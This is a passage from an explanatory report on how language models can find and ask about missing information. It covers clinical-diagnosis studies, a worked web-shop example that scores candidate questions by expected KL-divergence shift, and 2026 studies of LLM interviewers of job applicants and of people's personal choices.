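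The models often had the knowledge they needed. When Feng and colleagues withheld early diagnoses until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 points. Reordering the observations that came before the decisive one also changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. An interviewer may therefore reach a different conclusion when the same facts arrive in a different order, even if none are missing at the end.

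Counting questions is a poor way to measure how well a model identifies and asks for missing information. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that in non-emergency cases, models that asked more questions tended to take better medical histories, but some asked several questions and still scored poorly.

### The best question in the web-shop example

In the earlier web-shop example, the model answers PostgreSQL in 40 of 50 runs, MySQL in 8 and SQLite in 2. The user now tells the model to treat its answer as provisional and name the facts that could change it. Suppose it names how many orders the shop takes, which databases the hosting company supports and how many products the shop sells.

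All three sound sensible. The table shows 50 new runs for each likely reply, and its last column gives the KL divergence between the new answer distribution and the default one.

| Missing fact | User's reply | Chance of this reply | PostgreSQL | MySQL | SQLite | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Ten a day | 60% | 15 | 4 | 31 | 1.35 |
| Orders | Hundreds an hour | 40% | 48 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
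| Hosting | Any database | 90% | 42 | 6 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Hosting | MySQL only | 10% | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.83 |
| Products | Dozens | 50% | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0.00 |
| Products | Thousands | 50% | 41 | 8 | 1 | 0.01 |

The value of a question is the average shift its replies cause in the answer, weighted by how likely each reply is. For orders this is 0.6 × 1.35 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 0.86. For hosting it is 0.19, and for products it is below 0.01. The best question is therefore how many orders the shop takes. "MySQL only" would change the answer most, but few users would give that reply. The counts for products differ only within sampling variation, so the model named a factor that has no visible effect on its answer.

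If the shop takes ten orders a day, the model's answers still split 31 to 15 between SQLite and PostgreSQL, so the number of orders alone doesn't determine the answer and isn't a sufficient variable in the sense used in QuestBench. The calculation also ignores how serious a mistake would be. A shop whose host supports only MySQL can't use PostgreSQL at all, which might justify asking about hosting anyway.

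*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses this measure to choose medical tests. A language model generates plausible results for each available test and estimates the probability of disease after each result. From these estimates, the software, not the model, works out which test has the largest average shift relative to its cost and recommends it. It stops when no remaining test is likely to change the estimate enough. The system measures the shift rather than the fall in uncertainty because a worthless test that leaves a confident but wrong estimate unchanged can still appear to reduce uncertainty.

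### The interviewer's role

None of these studies separates the effect of the interviewer role from that of a plain instruction to ask. MediQ casts the model as a doctor's assistant, and the prompt that Handler and colleagues used combines four instructions. An experiment on the role would need to give a model the same incomplete questions with no instruction, with an instruction to ask for missing facts, and with that instruction plus the role. It could score the replies as *When and What to Ask* (2026) does, by removing details from a complete question and keeping a checklist of them. It could then count how many of the details that the default answer ignored appear in the model's reply.

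Two studies from 2026 make a model the interviewer and measure how well it learns a person's abilities or choices. Because the questions are about someone else, the studies are only indirect evidence about whether a model can question its own answers.

Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *Beyond the Resumé*, built a system for interviewing job applicants. One copy of GPT-5 asks the questions, and another acts as a judge, keeping a probability for each level (low, medium or high) of each skill on a list. They tested it on 180 simulated applicants, also played by GPT-5, each with one of six fixed skill profiles. After twelve questions, the judge's probabilities pointed to the right profile 76% of the time, compared with 17% from the CV alone, which is no better than guessing.

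The judge's probabilities were unstable unless the researchers showed it its previous ones. In one set of tests, they added an exchange containing no new evidence, such as a repetition or an irrelevant remark. When the judge estimated its probabilities from scratch each time, at least one changed by more than four points in at least 98% of these tests. When it also saw its previous probabilities, it kept them steady in 87% to 100% of the tests and still usually responded to real evidence.

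The interviewer asked better questions when it could see the list of skills. Also showing it the judge's current beliefs made little difference, perhaps because it could infer them from the conversation. If this carries over to a model's own answers, a list of relevant factors would improve its questions more than a report of its current uncertainty. But the applicants were simulated, and the same model played every role.

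Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested interviews with real people and had less success. A DeepSeek model questioned 46 adults for about an hour each on ten areas of their lives and personality, following up on unclear or revealing answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices from the transcripts. It was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person. Always predicting the most popular answer among the other participants would have been right 40.7% of the time.

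Tailoring the follow-up questions to the person didn't help either. For the 26 people who answered both kinds, accuracy was 40.2% with tailored follow-ups and 39.4% with four fixed ones. The transcripts did contain information, since they raised GPT-5's accuracy at identifying a person's Myers-Briggs personality type from 33% to 54%. But for 85% of the wrong predictions, a model that checked the transcript found nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviewer had asked about people's lives in general, not about the dilemmas they would face. Similarly, a model that asks the web-shop owner about the business in general may learn a lot without finding out how many orders come in.
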